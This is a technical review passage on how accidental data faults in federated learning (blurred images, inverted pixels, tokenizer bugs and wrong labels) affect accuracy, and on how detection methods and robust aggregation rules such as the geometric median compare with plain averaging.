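The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second measures how strongly the network responds to the image. Early in training, predictions are poor on every client, so differences in the second factor may dominate. Blurred or low-contrast images probably produce weaker responses.

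If that is the reason, sensor noise could be a problem for the method, because noise activates more filters and might make the gradient larger. Li and colleagues tested sensor noise and JPEG compression only in one set of runs, mixed with all their other distortions. FedNS raised accuracy there too, for example from 80.10% to 85.83% on CIFAR-10. These runs do not show how FedNS would handle clients that have only grainy or compressed pictures, or how much harm such clients do on their own. The PathMNIST results for this mixture are hard to interpret because the all-clean accuracy is listed as 92.34% instead of 87.74%. The higher figure matches the one for Fashion-MNIST and may be a copying error.

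FedNS correctly classified all 20 clients as clean or noisy on both CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST when it used batches of 16 or 32 images. With batches of one image, it classified 85% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75% on PathMNIST. Labeling every client noisy would also score 75%, because 15 of the 20 clients had distorted images.

### How much weight distorted clients should get

To find the best weights using FedNova on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues doubled the weight of the clean clients and multiplied the weight of clients with distorted photographs by a factor between 0 and 1. The second column of the table follows from these factors if all clients have datasets of the same size.

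| Factor for distorted clients | Clean clients' share of the total weight | Similar data on every client | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82.82% | 75.31% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 87.17% | 82.49% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 88.65% | 88.34% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 87.53% | 84.05% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 86.28% | 83.44% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 84.33% | 81.27% |

Accuracy was highest when the distorted clients, three quarters of the federation, had just under a third of the weight. Blurred photographs still contain useful shapes and colours. However, the total weight in this scheme rises from 0.5 in the first row to 1.25 in the last instead of staying at one, so the factor changes the size of each round's step as well as the balance between clients. Slower progress may explain some of the poor result when the factor is zero.

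With this weighting, FedNova improved on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy stayed about the same. When data was spread evenly, its accuracy rose from 73.54% to 93.31% on EuroSAT, from 28.62% to 48.50% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 55.36% to 80.82% on PathMNIST. These gains partly make up for the missing baseline. The clients held the same images with and without FedNS, so the 25 points recovered on PathMNIST had been lost because distorted clients were given too much weight, not because good images were scarce. A different network, ConvMixer, gained about as much on PathMNIST.

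Reweighting helped plain FedAvg much less, which is puzzling. When data are evenly spread, all clients take the same number of local steps, so FedNova has nothing to adjust and should behave almost exactly like FedAvg. On PathMNIST without reweighting, FedNova scored 55.36% and FedAvg 54.80%. With reweighting, FedNova reached 80.82% and FedAvg only 63.89%. Li and colleagues do not explain this gap. Perhaps weights that do not add up to one affect the result differently when a server averages whole models than when it averages changes to them. Until the gap is explained, the larger gains call for some caution.

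FedTrimmedAvg, a robust aggregation rule, discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 16.97%, compared with 24.32% for plain FedAvg. Because 15 of the 20 clients had distorted images, the clean clients were the outliers, and the rule may have discarded their values. On Fashion-MNIST, where the distortions did little harm, FedTrimmedAvg beat FedAvg by 2 points.

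### Mistaking unusual photographs for bad ones

K-means always returns the requested number of groups, so FedNS would label some clients noisy and reduce their weight even if all 20 were clean. These might include a hospital whose scans are naturally smooth, or a phone whose owner takes pictures at night. In the mildest setting, where the 15 clients had distorted half of their images at medium severity, FedNS raised average accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.5 on CIFAR-100. An average can still hide a large loss for a few clients with unusual images. Heterogeneous data also make the groups harder to separate, and Li and colleagues report detection accuracy only for evenly spread data.

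Scott and colleagues measured this difficulty for a different warning sign, the model's average uncertainty about a client's images. When clients had fairly similar mixtures of classes, a client with noisy images ranked as more suspicious than a clean one 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost always on SVHN. When the mixtures were very uneven, this fell to 76% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on SVHN.

Telling corrupted clients from clean ones may also take more than one round. *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simulation with images from kidney-stone operations, in which 30% of the 20 clients had corrupted images, each in its own way. The detector combined a network's errors in reconstructing the images with how far each client's model diverged from the others. At first, clean and corrupted clients looked the same. They began to separate by round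 10 and were clearly distinct by round 20, but by then the corrupted clients had contributed to the model for many rounds.

### Checking the cameras before training starts

Waffle, a more recent method by Licciardi and colleagues, examines clients' images before the first round without sending them to the server. Each client compresses its image collection into a single summary picture, made from the patterns along which its images vary most. The client then measures how much coarse and fine structure the picture contains and sends only these measurements. The server excludes clients whose measurements resemble those of blurred or noisy collections. It learns the difference beforehand from public images, which it divides among simulated clients and distorts for half of them. Licciardi and colleagues call the affected clients malicious, but they present noise and blur as common results of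 sensor wear, poor calibration and interference.

Licciardi and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the structure. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency over the whole picture, but small local warps can change it considerably. The wavelet scattering transform applies short wave-shaped filters of different sizes to the picture and takes absolute values, one or more times, then averages the results. Small warps change it less, and it is hard to reverse, which helps keep the images private.

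When 40% of the clients were corrupted, the wavelet version worked much better on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. At the reported rates for a federation of 100 clients, it would find 37 of the 40 corrupted clients on CIFAR-10 and 23 on Fashion-MNIST, and wrongly exclude about one clean client on each. The Fourier version did badly on CIFAR-100, where it would find 36 corrupted clients but also exclude about 53 of the 60 clean ones.

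The study includes the baseline that the FedNS paper lacks:

| Test accuracy with FedAvg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clients only | 75.5% | 50.3% | 17.0% |
| All clients, 40% of them corrupted | 73.7% | 48.7% | 16.4% |
| After the wavelet filter | 74.9% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
| After the Fourier filter | 73.8% | 47.1% | 11.6% |

Including the corrupted clients lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points compared with leaving them out, which is about as large as the paper's error margins. On CIFAR-100, the Fourier filter's false alarms did several times more harm than the blur and noise. The study reports no result with only clean clients, so it does not show how much accuracy the federation lost when 40% of its clients had bad images instead of good ones.

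The drop in accuracy may not stay small with stronger models. These networks reached about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for those of Li and colleagues, and a weak classifier may rely mostly on coarse shapes and colours that survive blur. The corrupted clients were also a minority here. Waffle needs public images with textures similar to the clients' own, and clients with unusually smooth pictures might still resemble clients with blurred ones.

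*RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement, wavelet scattering, to sort clients into groups rather than exclude them.

### When the bad cameras stay in use

FedNS and Waffle reduce the influence of clients with distorted data, but a hospital that keeps a faulty scanner needs a model that works on distorted inputs. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift*, using 20 simulated hospitals that trained a model to recognize types of bleeding in brain scans. Four of the hospitals had scans with either sensor noise or motion blur. With noise, the FedAvg model correctly classified 76.77% of clean scans but only 53.66% of noisy ones. With motion blur, it correctly classified 75.97% of clean scans and 68.69% of blurred ones.

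Wu and colleagues take the reverse approach to FedNS. Their server gives more weight to clients on which the model does badly, which are often those with distorted scans. In the runs with noise, one version of this weighting raised accuracy on noisy scans by 7.73 points but lowered it on clean scans by 3.33. They also changed the local training to favour models whose error stays low when their parameters shift slightly. Together, the two changes improved accuracy on both kinds of scan, to 78.09% on clean and 63.83% on noisy.

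## Inverted images and garbled text on some phones

A software bug can corrupt the data on every phone that installs the faulty update, whereas a dirty lens spoils the photographs on only one phone. The bug usually corrupts the data in the same way on each phone, so averaging across phones does not cancel the errors. Owners may not notice, because the app can garble the copy it prepares for the model while the original photograph or message still looks normal on screen.

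*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes faults in splitting text into words and in encoding pixels as very common. For example, Federated EMNIST, the collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer that the paper uses, stores light and dark the opposite way round from the version of MNIST, an older collection of digits, that comes with Google's TensorFlow software. Anyone who trained a model on one and used it on the other without checking would have an inversion bug.

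People could manually inspect the bad data in the radiology project described earlier, but nobody is allowed to inspect private messages on phones that way.

### Joined words in a keyboard app

Augenstein and colleagues at Google proposed a substitute for looking at the data. Engineers use federated learning to train a generative model, then inspect the new examples it produces, which resemble its training data. To keep the model from repeating anyone's private text, the system limits the size of each user's update and adds random noise to the combined result. This provides differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one user changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance called $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

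The first test case was a keyboard that predicts the next word. A program called a tokenizer splits each sentence into words, and the model treats any word outside its fixed vocabulary as unknown. The simulated bug joined the first two words of a sentence, so that "Good day to you" began with the single unknown word "Good day". The dataset contained posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and each user was a client. The bug affected 10% of the sentences.

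The first symptom would be a rise in the rate of unknown words, which keyboard engineers normally track, but that rate alone doesn't reveal the cause. Augenstein and colleagues found the cause with two models. The first was the word-prediction model, which can also generate sentences. After the bug, too many of its sentences began with an unknown word. The second model learned to spell only the unknown words. Its most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the bug, but with it, seven of the top ten were word pairs such as "i have" and "this is". The space inside each pair suggests a fault in the tokenizer.

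The privacy guarantee in this example was fairly weak. Its $\varepsilon$ was 9.22, which allows one user's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 10,000. This is a worst-case limit, and more users would lower it.

### Inverted handwriting in a banking app

The second test case was a banking app that used a trained neural network on each phone to read handwriting on cheques. A faulty update then inverted the pixels on half of the phones, so the handwriting appeared as light strokes on dark paper. The network misread most of the handwriting on those phones, and their owners would have had to correct its mistakes more often.

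This bug occurred when the app used the model, not during training, so the network's parameters did not change and phones without the bug kept working normally. The damage could spread to those phones only if the affected ones trained a shared model on their inverted images.

To find the cause, Augenstein and colleagues split the phones by whether the network had high or low accuracy on them, and trained an image generator on each group. They used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so the phones trained it, with the same limits and noise as before, while the server trained the generator. Both generators produced crude characters, but comparing the two sets clearly showed the inversion, even though at least a fifth of the phones in the low-accuracy group had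 normal images. That group had 2,125 of the 3,400 phones, and only half of all phones had the bug.

The simulation itself gave no meaningful privacy, with an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 million. The paper's values between 1.48 and 2.38 for a realistic case are calculations for an app with 2 million users and 1,000 phones per round, compared with 10 per round in the simulation. With 100 times as many phones, the averaged update could contain the same amount of noise, but each phone's contribution to the update would be 100 times smaller and therefore much better hidden.

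Both bugs affected a lot of data. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs work to handle bugs that affect only a little data, and that repeated attempts to tune the generators would use up the privacy guarantee.

### Training on inverted images and reversed text

Pillutla and colleagues measured what happens when clients do train on data like this. In one task, the clients were 1,000 writers from EMNIST, and the model had to recognize 62 digits and letters. The corrupted clients had negatives of their images. In the other task, each client was a role in one of Shakespeare's plays, and the model had to predict a letter from the 20 characters before it. The corrupted clients had reversed text.

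The labels stayed the same in both tasks. For example, in the phrase "the geometric median's robustness", a clean client learns to predict the "m" in "median's" from "geometric", while a corrupted client learns to predict it from "or s'naide", which is the text after the "m" in reverse. The test data were clean.

With plain FedAvg, a linear classifier recognized 64.3% of the handwritten characters when every client had clean data, and 41.2% when clients with inverted images held a quarter of the total weight.

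A linear classifier is especially vulnerable to this fault. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each character, and picks the character with the highest score. If it labels two images "A", it must also label their average "A". Now take any image $x$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and average it with its negative:

$$\tfrac12\,x+\tfrac12\,(1-x)=\tfrac12$$

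Averaging any image with its negative gives the same flat grey picture. A linear classifier that correctly read both an A and its negative would have to label their average "A" too. If it also correctly read a B and its negative, it would have to label the same grey picture "B". It can't do both, so learning from inverted images tends to make it less accurate on normal ones.

Deep networks do not have this limitation. A convolutional network can use some filters for dark strokes and others for light ones. A network that reads 20 characters can probably detect which way the text runs and learn separate rules for each direction.

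### The geometric median

Robust aggregation tries to limit the damage at the point where the server combines the updates. Pillutla and colleagues replaced the average with the geometric median, the point $v$ that has the smallest total distance to the clients' parameters $w_i$, counting each distance by the client's weight $\alpha_i$:

$$\min_v\;\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert v-w_i\rVert$$

The average minimizes the sum of the squared distances instead. For a model with a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

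Suppose four equally weighted clients train a model with two parameters. Three clean clients return (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a corrupted one returns (10, 10). The average is (3, 3), well outside the triangle formed by the clean clients' values. The geometric median is (1, 1), where the line from the first client's value to the corrupted one crosses the line between the other two. If the corrupted client returned (100, 100), the average would move to (25.5, 25.5) and the geometric median would stay at (1, 1). The strength of a client's pull on the geometric median depends only on its weight, whereas its pull on the average also grows with distance.

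The table shows the results for the linear classifier. For the last row, Pillutla and colleagues also gave each client some parameters of its own, which the client added to the shared ones and never sent to the server.

| Accuracy of the linear classifier on EMNIST | All clients clean | A quarter of the weight corrupted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |
| Geometric median | 62.9% | 52.8% | 10.1 |
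| Geometric median with personal parameters | 69.9% | 66.4% | 3.5 |

The clients held the same data in the first two rows, so the 11.6 points that the geometric median recovered had been lost because of how the server combined the models, not because there were too few good images. There is no clean-only baseline to show how much more a perfect combining rule could have recovered. Personal parameters may help because a client with inverted images can use them to fit the inversion, so the shared parameters absorb less of it. They also raised FedAvg's accuracy to 70.1% when all clients were clean.

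For the deep models, the choice of aggregation rule hardly affected accuracy. FedAvg and the geometric median scored nearly the same with a convolutional network on the handwriting data, and on Shakespeare the difference was within the variation between runs. (In the first version of the paper, FedAvg did better with the convolutional network.) The similar scores suggest that the corrupted clients' updates did not stand out enough for the geometric median to reduce their influence much. The corrupted data could still have done harm by lowering both scores by the same amount.

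The geometric median did protect the convolutional network from parameters deliberately designed to reverse the average. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, FedAvg's accuracy fell to almost zero, while the geometric median kept it above 60%. A client that trains honestly on inverted images cannot easily produce such an extreme update.

### When clean clients differ

In the greenhouse example, the fitted slope was 1 for the seven greenhouses with clean data and 0.5 for the three with noisy data. The average slope was 0.85 and the median was 1, so using the median removes the error completely here.

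But suppose the seven clean greenhouses grow different plants, with true slopes of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The average of all ten slopes is still 0.85. The median is now halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 0.8 and 0.9, which is also 0.85. The noisy clients' slopes are no longer clearly separate from the rest, and the median is no better than the average.

A median can also do harm when no data is corrupted. If three greenhouses had good thermometers and a plant with a true slope of 0.5, the median would still be 1 and would not reflect their data. This is probably why the linear classifier scored 1.4 points lower with the geometric median when all clients were clean. Pillutla and colleagues found that this drop disappeared when every client's data came from the same distribution.

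### The limit at half the weight

The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, so corrupted clients with less than half of the total weight cannot move it arbitrarily far from the clean ones. The average has a breakdown point of zero, because a single client can move it any distance. No rule of this kind can have a breakdown point above one half.

For linear models fitted by least squares, Pillutla and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the corruption level is below one half and the clients do enough local training, the squared error shrinks by roughly half in each round until it reaches a floor. The floor rises with the differences between clients and with the factor

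$$\frac{1}{(1-2\theta)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is an upper limit on the share of corrupted clients in any round. The factor is 6.25 when $\theta$ is 0.3 and 100 when $\theta$ is 0.45, so the guarantee becomes very weak well before one half.

The share of corrupted clients can vary a lot between rounds because the server picks clients at random. If a quarter of a large population is corrupted and the server picks ten clients per round, at least five of the ten will be corrupted in about 8% of rounds. With 100 clients per round, half or more are almost never corrupted.

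The two bugs that Augenstein and colleagues simulated would be difficult for any such rule to handle. The banking app's update inverted the images on half of the phones, which is the limit for a median if all phones have equal weight. If more phones had the bug, the median would start to shift towards their updates. The tokenizer bug affected 10% of sentences across all users, so about 10% of nearly every client's data would be corrupted, leaving no group of clean clients from which to take a median.

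### Taking a median under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, makes robust rules harder to use. Pillutla and colleagues explain the basic method with an example in which the server should learn only the sum of two clients' numbers. The clients agree on a random number, which one adds to its own number and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock.

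Suppose the numbers are 12 and 30, the random number is 95 and the limit is 100. The first client sends 12 + 95 = 107, which wraps around to 7. The second sends 30 − 95 = −65, which wraps around to 35. Each number sent looks random to the server, but their sum is 42, the correct total.

The random numbers cancel in a sum, so this method adds little overhead when computing averages. A median requires comparing individual updates, which the server cannot see. Cryptographic methods can compute functions like the median without revealing the inputs, but they require too much extra communication to be practical for large models with many clients.

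Pillutla and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the geometric median as a series of weighted averages, with a method based on an algorithm that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. The server sends every client its current estimate of the median.
2. Each client divides its normal weight by the distance between its own parameters and the estimate, so distant clients count for less. (A tiny minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
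3. Secure aggregation computes the new weighted average, which becomes the next estimate.

In the example with four clients, the estimate starts at the average, (3, 3), and moves to (1.69, 1.69), then (1.21, 1.21), then (1.07, 1.07), approaching the true value of (1, 1). Pillutla and colleagues used three such steps in each round of training, which tripled the amount of communication. A one-step version weights each client by the inverse of the size of its update. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, the linear classifier reached 51.4% accuracy with one step and 52.8% with three.

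The method relies on each client to calculate its own weight correctly. An attacker could cheat, but a client that follows the protocol will not, even if its data is bad. The method keeps the weights secret from the server, so the engineers do not learn which phones are far from the median. It can reduce the effect of a bug, but the engineers would still need something like the generative models to find the bug.

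### Other robust rules

Several older rules require access to every client's update. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean is the rule that FedTrimmedAvg uses. Krum chooses the single update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean and Krum also require an estimate of how many clients are corrupted.

In a test with flipped labels on tweets, the geometric median was more robust than the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, but less robust than a version of Krum that combines several updates. *FedReFT* (2025) uses the geometric median to combine the small sets of parameters that clients use to adapt a pre-trained model.

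All these rules lose some information when the data are good. *Robust and efficient aggregation for distributed learning* (2022) notes that rules based on medians and trimmed means need many more participants than averaging to perform equally well when there is no corruption. If a single parameter is normally distributed across clients, the median needs about 57% more clients than the average to be equally precise.

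Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm accidental faults do under plain averaging. In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared FedAvg with Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in 496 configurations, running each ten times. Besides attacks, they simulated four data faults: missing examples, missing examples of the rarer classes, noisy images, and overlapping classes, in which copies of images from one class carry the label of another.

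On two general image datasets, most of these faults had a negligible effect on FedAvg. Krum did worse than the other rules on heterogeneous data even when every client was clean. No single rule was best in every case, but an ensemble of the rules was the best choice in 75% of cases.

Eslami Abyane and colleagues left out faults in the training program because all clients run the same code, so such a fault would affect every client at once. Phones do not always run the same code, because they can install an update at different times, as in the banking example. The researchers also did not test inverted images. Of the four faults they tested on real medical images from several sites, only wrong labels did noticeable damage.

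## Wrong labels, and when plain averaging does better than robust rules

Wrong labels usually do some harm under plain averaging, unlike noisy photographs, which are sometimes harmless. Wrong labels are also common, because clinicians differ in skill and many organisations save money by taking labels from automatic tools or from the text around a picture on a web page. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an error rate of about 39% for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures with labels from shopping sites.

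### Accuracy falls in a straight line

Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, derived a limit on the effect of wrong labels that holds for any federated algorithm. Take a model with parameters $W$ and calculate its average loss twice, once with the clients' labels and once with the correct ones. The difference, $G(W)$, obeys

$$G(W)\le\Omega\;E_X\left[\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\sum_{i}\left|P(Y=i\mid X)-P_k(Y=i\mid X)\right|\right]$$

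where $P$ is the true probability that input $X$ belongs to class $i$, $P_k$ is the probability that client $k$ labels it that way, and $\Omega$ is the largest output the network can produce.

Suppose two clients hold 25 examples each, and one of them has three wrong labels. Each wrong label counts twice because it removes probability from the correct class and adds it to another, so the expression after $\Omega$ is 2 × 3/50 = 0.12. If the other client also has one wrong label, the expression rises to 0.16. The limit is proportional to the share of wrong labels in the whole federation, regardless of which client holds them.

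The proof assumes that all clients have the same kinds of inputs. It also gives only an upper bound, which Ke and colleagues acknowledge may be far above the true difference. For a common type of network with $L$ layers, $\Omega$ can grow with the number of rounds $t$ as fast as $t^{L+1}$, so the bound rises as training continues. The theorem therefore does not prove that test accuracy falls in a straight line, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

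In the first, Ke and colleagues divided the handwritten digits of MNIST between two clients. They changed between 0% and 90% of each client's labels to other digits at random, in steps of ten points, and trained a model for each of the 100 combinations. A linear formula based on the share of wrong labels explained 98% of the variation in accuracy.

Wrong labels need not cause so large a loss. If half of the sevens have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine digits, "7" is still nine times as common as any other label for a seven. A model that learned only the most common label for each kind of image would lose little accuracy. The steady fall in accuracy suggests that the networks also learned individual wrong labels.

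### From learning to memorising

Ke and colleagues next trained on CIFAR-10 with 4 and 15 clients, each with up to 8% wrong labels. They chose this range because human annotators in one case study made errors on about 4.8% of examples. Training loss fell more slowly when more labels were wrong. With four clients, test accuracy under FedAvg and two of its variants rose for about 20 rounds and then declined, and the decline was greater with more wrong labels.

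The usual explanation is that a network learns regular patterns first and memorises exceptions later. The gradient formula from the section on blurred photographs shows why. The size of an example's gradient at the last layer is proportional to $\lVert p-y\rVert_1$, the total gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the gap is about 1.8 for every example, whether its label is right or wrong. If 8 labels in 100 are wrong, they contribute about 8% of the total gradient size, and the gradients from random errors partly cancel one another.

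Later, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The gap is now 0.02 for each of the 92 correctly labelled examples and almost 2 for each of the 8 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples account for 16 of the total of about 17.8, or 90%. From then on, the network reduces its training loss mainly by fitting the wrong labels one by one.

The server averages these changes into the global model, and returning clients add the same changes again in the next round. The clean clients then receive a model that has partly adapted to errors in data they have never seen. A phone that takes part only once or twice cannot build up this effect, so very large federations may suffer less from memorisation, but Ke and colleagues tested at most 30 clients.

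Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) observed memorisation more directly in *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*. They picked one of 100 clients at random and tracked its loss separately for correct and wrong labels. Under FedAvg, the loss on the wrong labels fell sharply, which means the model was learning them.

Stopping early would avoid some of the damage, but the server needs correctly labelled test data to detect when accuracy peaks. Amgain and colleagues report each method's best accuracy in any round, so their figures leave out any later damage.

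### How much the spread between clients matters

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Stability in Quality-Aware Federated Learning*, tested whether the distribution of wrong labels among clients affects accuracy. Five clients held 12,000 MNIST images each, with an average of 10% of labels wrong. Accuracy was 88.8% when every client had exactly 10% wrong labels, and 88.9% when the rates ranged from 5% to 15% or from 4% to 16%. Accuracy here seems to depend only on the average rate, but the rates differed little between clients.

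Amgain and colleagues tested a wider range in their experiments on CIFAR-10. At each noisy client, they replaced a share of the labels with random ones. This share varied between clients, from a set minimum up to 100%. The third column below gives the expected average share for the whole federation, which follows from the first two columns.

| Clients with noisy labels | Labels replaced at each | Average over all clients | Accuracy with FedAvg |
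|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20–100% | 42% | 70.21% |
| 85% | 20–100% | 51% | 62.16% |
| 70% | 50–100% | 52.5% | 64.14% |
| 100% | 20–100% | 60% | 53.39% |
| 85% | 50–100% | 63.75% | 53.74% |
| 100% | 50–100% | 75% | 41.87% |

A straight line from the first row to the last passes within 3 points of the other four, so the linear pattern holds here too. How the wrong labels are spread across clients has a smaller effect. Accuracy was 2 points higher with 30% clean clients than with 15%, even though the average noise was slightly higher (third row against second). Results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so this difference could be chance. But Scott and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7 points higher when they put the same number of wrong labels on two clients instead of six.

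### Errors on hard examples

People make most of their labelling mistakes on ambiguous examples. Yan and colleagues imitated this by labelling MNIST with a trained network's predictions, so a network with 80% accuracy gave about 20% wrong labels. These errors did less harm than the same number of random ones. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, whereas with random errors it fell linearly. Random errors at a 20% rate also made accuracy decline late in training, but the network's errors had no obvious effect of this kind.

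A likely reason is that a badly written 1 labelled "7" already looks somewhat like a 7, so learning it shifts the boundary between the two classes slightly. A clear 0 labelled "7" fits no pattern, so the network can learn it only by memorising it. However, one network's mistakes may be unusually easy for another network to learn.

Jiang and colleagues tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from paid annotators, about 40% of which are wrong. They measured precision, the share of the model's answers for a class that are correct, averaged over classes. FedAvg reached 81.37% with the annotators' errors, but only 72.10% with random errors that rose from 0% at the first client to 40% at the last. The random errors did more harm because of their randomness, even though they affected half as many labels, an average of 20%.

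Yan and colleagues also treat label correction as a game, in which each client spends its own resources correcting its labels while every client benefits from the better model. Clients that act in their own interest correct fewer labels than would be best for the group, so the global model is less accurate than it could be.

### What averaging does with a mislabelled client

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that plain averaging is often a better choice than robust aggregation when some clients have wrong labels. They describe the mislabelling as an attack, but their mislabelled clients follow the protocol exactly, so the result also applies to accidental mislabelling. In their method, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients at every step, instead of training for several steps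 first.

Their analysis depends on three quantities:

- $\delta$ is the share of mislabelled clients, which equals the corruption level because all clients have equally large datasets.
- $\xi$ measures heterogeneity. It is the largest distance between any clean client's gradient and the average gradient of the clean clients.
- $A$ measures disturbance. It is the largest distance between a mislabelled client's gradient and that same clean average.

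The plain average of all gradients is $(1-\delta)$ times the clean average plus $\delta$ times the mislabelled one. It therefore lies at most $\delta A$ from the clean average. Peng and colleagues prove that training with the plain average leaves an error of order $\delta^2A^2$ however long it continues. (They measure error by the squared gradient of the clean clients' loss, which is zero at a solution.)

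This guarantee is useful only if $A$ has a limit. An attacker who sends made-up parameters can make $A$ as large as he likes, but a wrong label cannot. In a linear classifier, the gradient for one image consists of its pixel values multiplied by the entries of $p-y$, which always lie between −1 and 1, so a wrong label can change the gradient's direction but cannot make it arbitrarily long.

For a robust rule, the guarantee depends on $\xi$ instead. Peng and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-robust if its result is always within $\rho\,\xi$ of the clean average, which leaves an error of order $\rho^2\xi^2$. When less than a third of the clients have wrong labels, $\rho$ cannot be smaller than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, and when half of them do, no $\rho$-robust rule exists.

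With one mislabelled client in ten, the smallest possible $\rho$ is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The best robust rule then guarantees a distance of at most $0.125\,\xi$, against $0.1\,A$ for the plain average, so the average has the better guarantee when $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$. For the trimmed mean with nine clean clients, Peng and colleagues could prove only $\rho=1.125$, so the average has the better guarantee when $A$ is less than $11.25\,\xi$. These are worst-case guarantees, and a robust rule can do much better in practice.

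When clients hold very different data, a clean client's gradient can be about as far from the average as a mislabelled client's, so $A$ and $\xi$ are similar. For that case, Peng and colleagues compare four rules:

| Rule | How it works | Order of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Counts every client | $\delta^2\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values of each parameter | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ |
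| FABA | Repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ |
| Centred clipping | Shortens updates that are far from a reference point | $\delta\,\xi^2$ |

They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ unless it is given a list of the clean clients. For example, nine clients might send similar gradients while the tenth sends a different one. The tenth may have wrong labels, or its data may be correct but unusual, while one of the other nine has wrong labels that happen to make its gradient look normal. The server receives the same ten gradients in both cases, so it produces the same model, even though the correct model differs.

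### The client with all the sevens

A rule that discards outliers can also discard clean clients with unusual data. Suppose ten clients with correct labels each hold images of a different digit, and one pixel is lit only in sevens. The client with the sevens sends an update that would increase the weight connecting this pixel to the answer "7" by, say, 0.9. The pixel's value is zero in the other nine clients' images, so their updates don't change that weight.

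The plain average increases the weight by 0.09. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the ten values and averages the remaining eight, which are all zero. The median is also zero, so with either rule the model learns nothing about sevens from this pixel, even though every label is correct. If one of the other clients mislabelled its digits, the plain average would include a tenth of the resulting error, but the model would still learn the sevens.

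### One mislabelled client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten clients, one of which changed labels from $b$ to $9-b$, so that a 2 became a 7. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread over the clients and what share of its labels this client changed. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network on MNIST. LFighter, a defence designed for swapped labels, sorts the clients' gradients into groups and discards the smaller, denser group.

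| Spread of digits | Labels changed at one client | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 0% | 94.41% | 93.85% | 94.10% | 94.20% | 94.29% |
| Nearly even | 100% | 94.15% | 93.82% | 94.23% | 94.37% | 93.71% |
| Uneven | 0% | 94.07% | 92.51% | 94.04% | 91.70% | 91.34% |
| Uneven | 100% | 83.27% | 83.05% | 94.26% | 94.49% | 80.54% |
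| Extremely uneven | 0% | 94.56% | 91.64% | 86.78% | 86.81% | 80.08% |
| Extremely uneven | 100% | 85.05% | 82.78% | 77.31% | 81.62% | 72.58% |

With extremely uneven data, the plain average was best in both rows. Its lead was largest when no labels were wrong, so most of the robust rules' losses came from the rules themselves rather than from bad data. FABA and LFighter lost nearly 8 points in that row. A model that never learned one of the ten digits would lose slightly more, so both rules were probably discarding a client that held most of the examples of some digit.

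The result fails in the fourth row, where the digits were uneven but most clients still had several, and all of one client's labels were wrong. FABA and LFighter apparently identified the bad client, and they beat the plain average by 11 points. LFighter had a similar lead when the unevenness was between "uneven" and "extremely uneven". The paper's title is therefore too general. The plain average is safer when a client has only some wrong labels or when clean clients differ greatly. With 60% of the client's labels changed, the plain average and LFighter were level on uneven data (93.72% and 93.77%), and the plain average was well ahead on extremely uneven data.

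With a linear classifier and digits spread evenly across clients, plain averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules, which agrees with Pillutla and colleagues' finding for inverted images. When each client held a single class and two or three of the ten clients had wrong labels, averaging was still generally best, though every rule did worse than when only one client had wrong labels.

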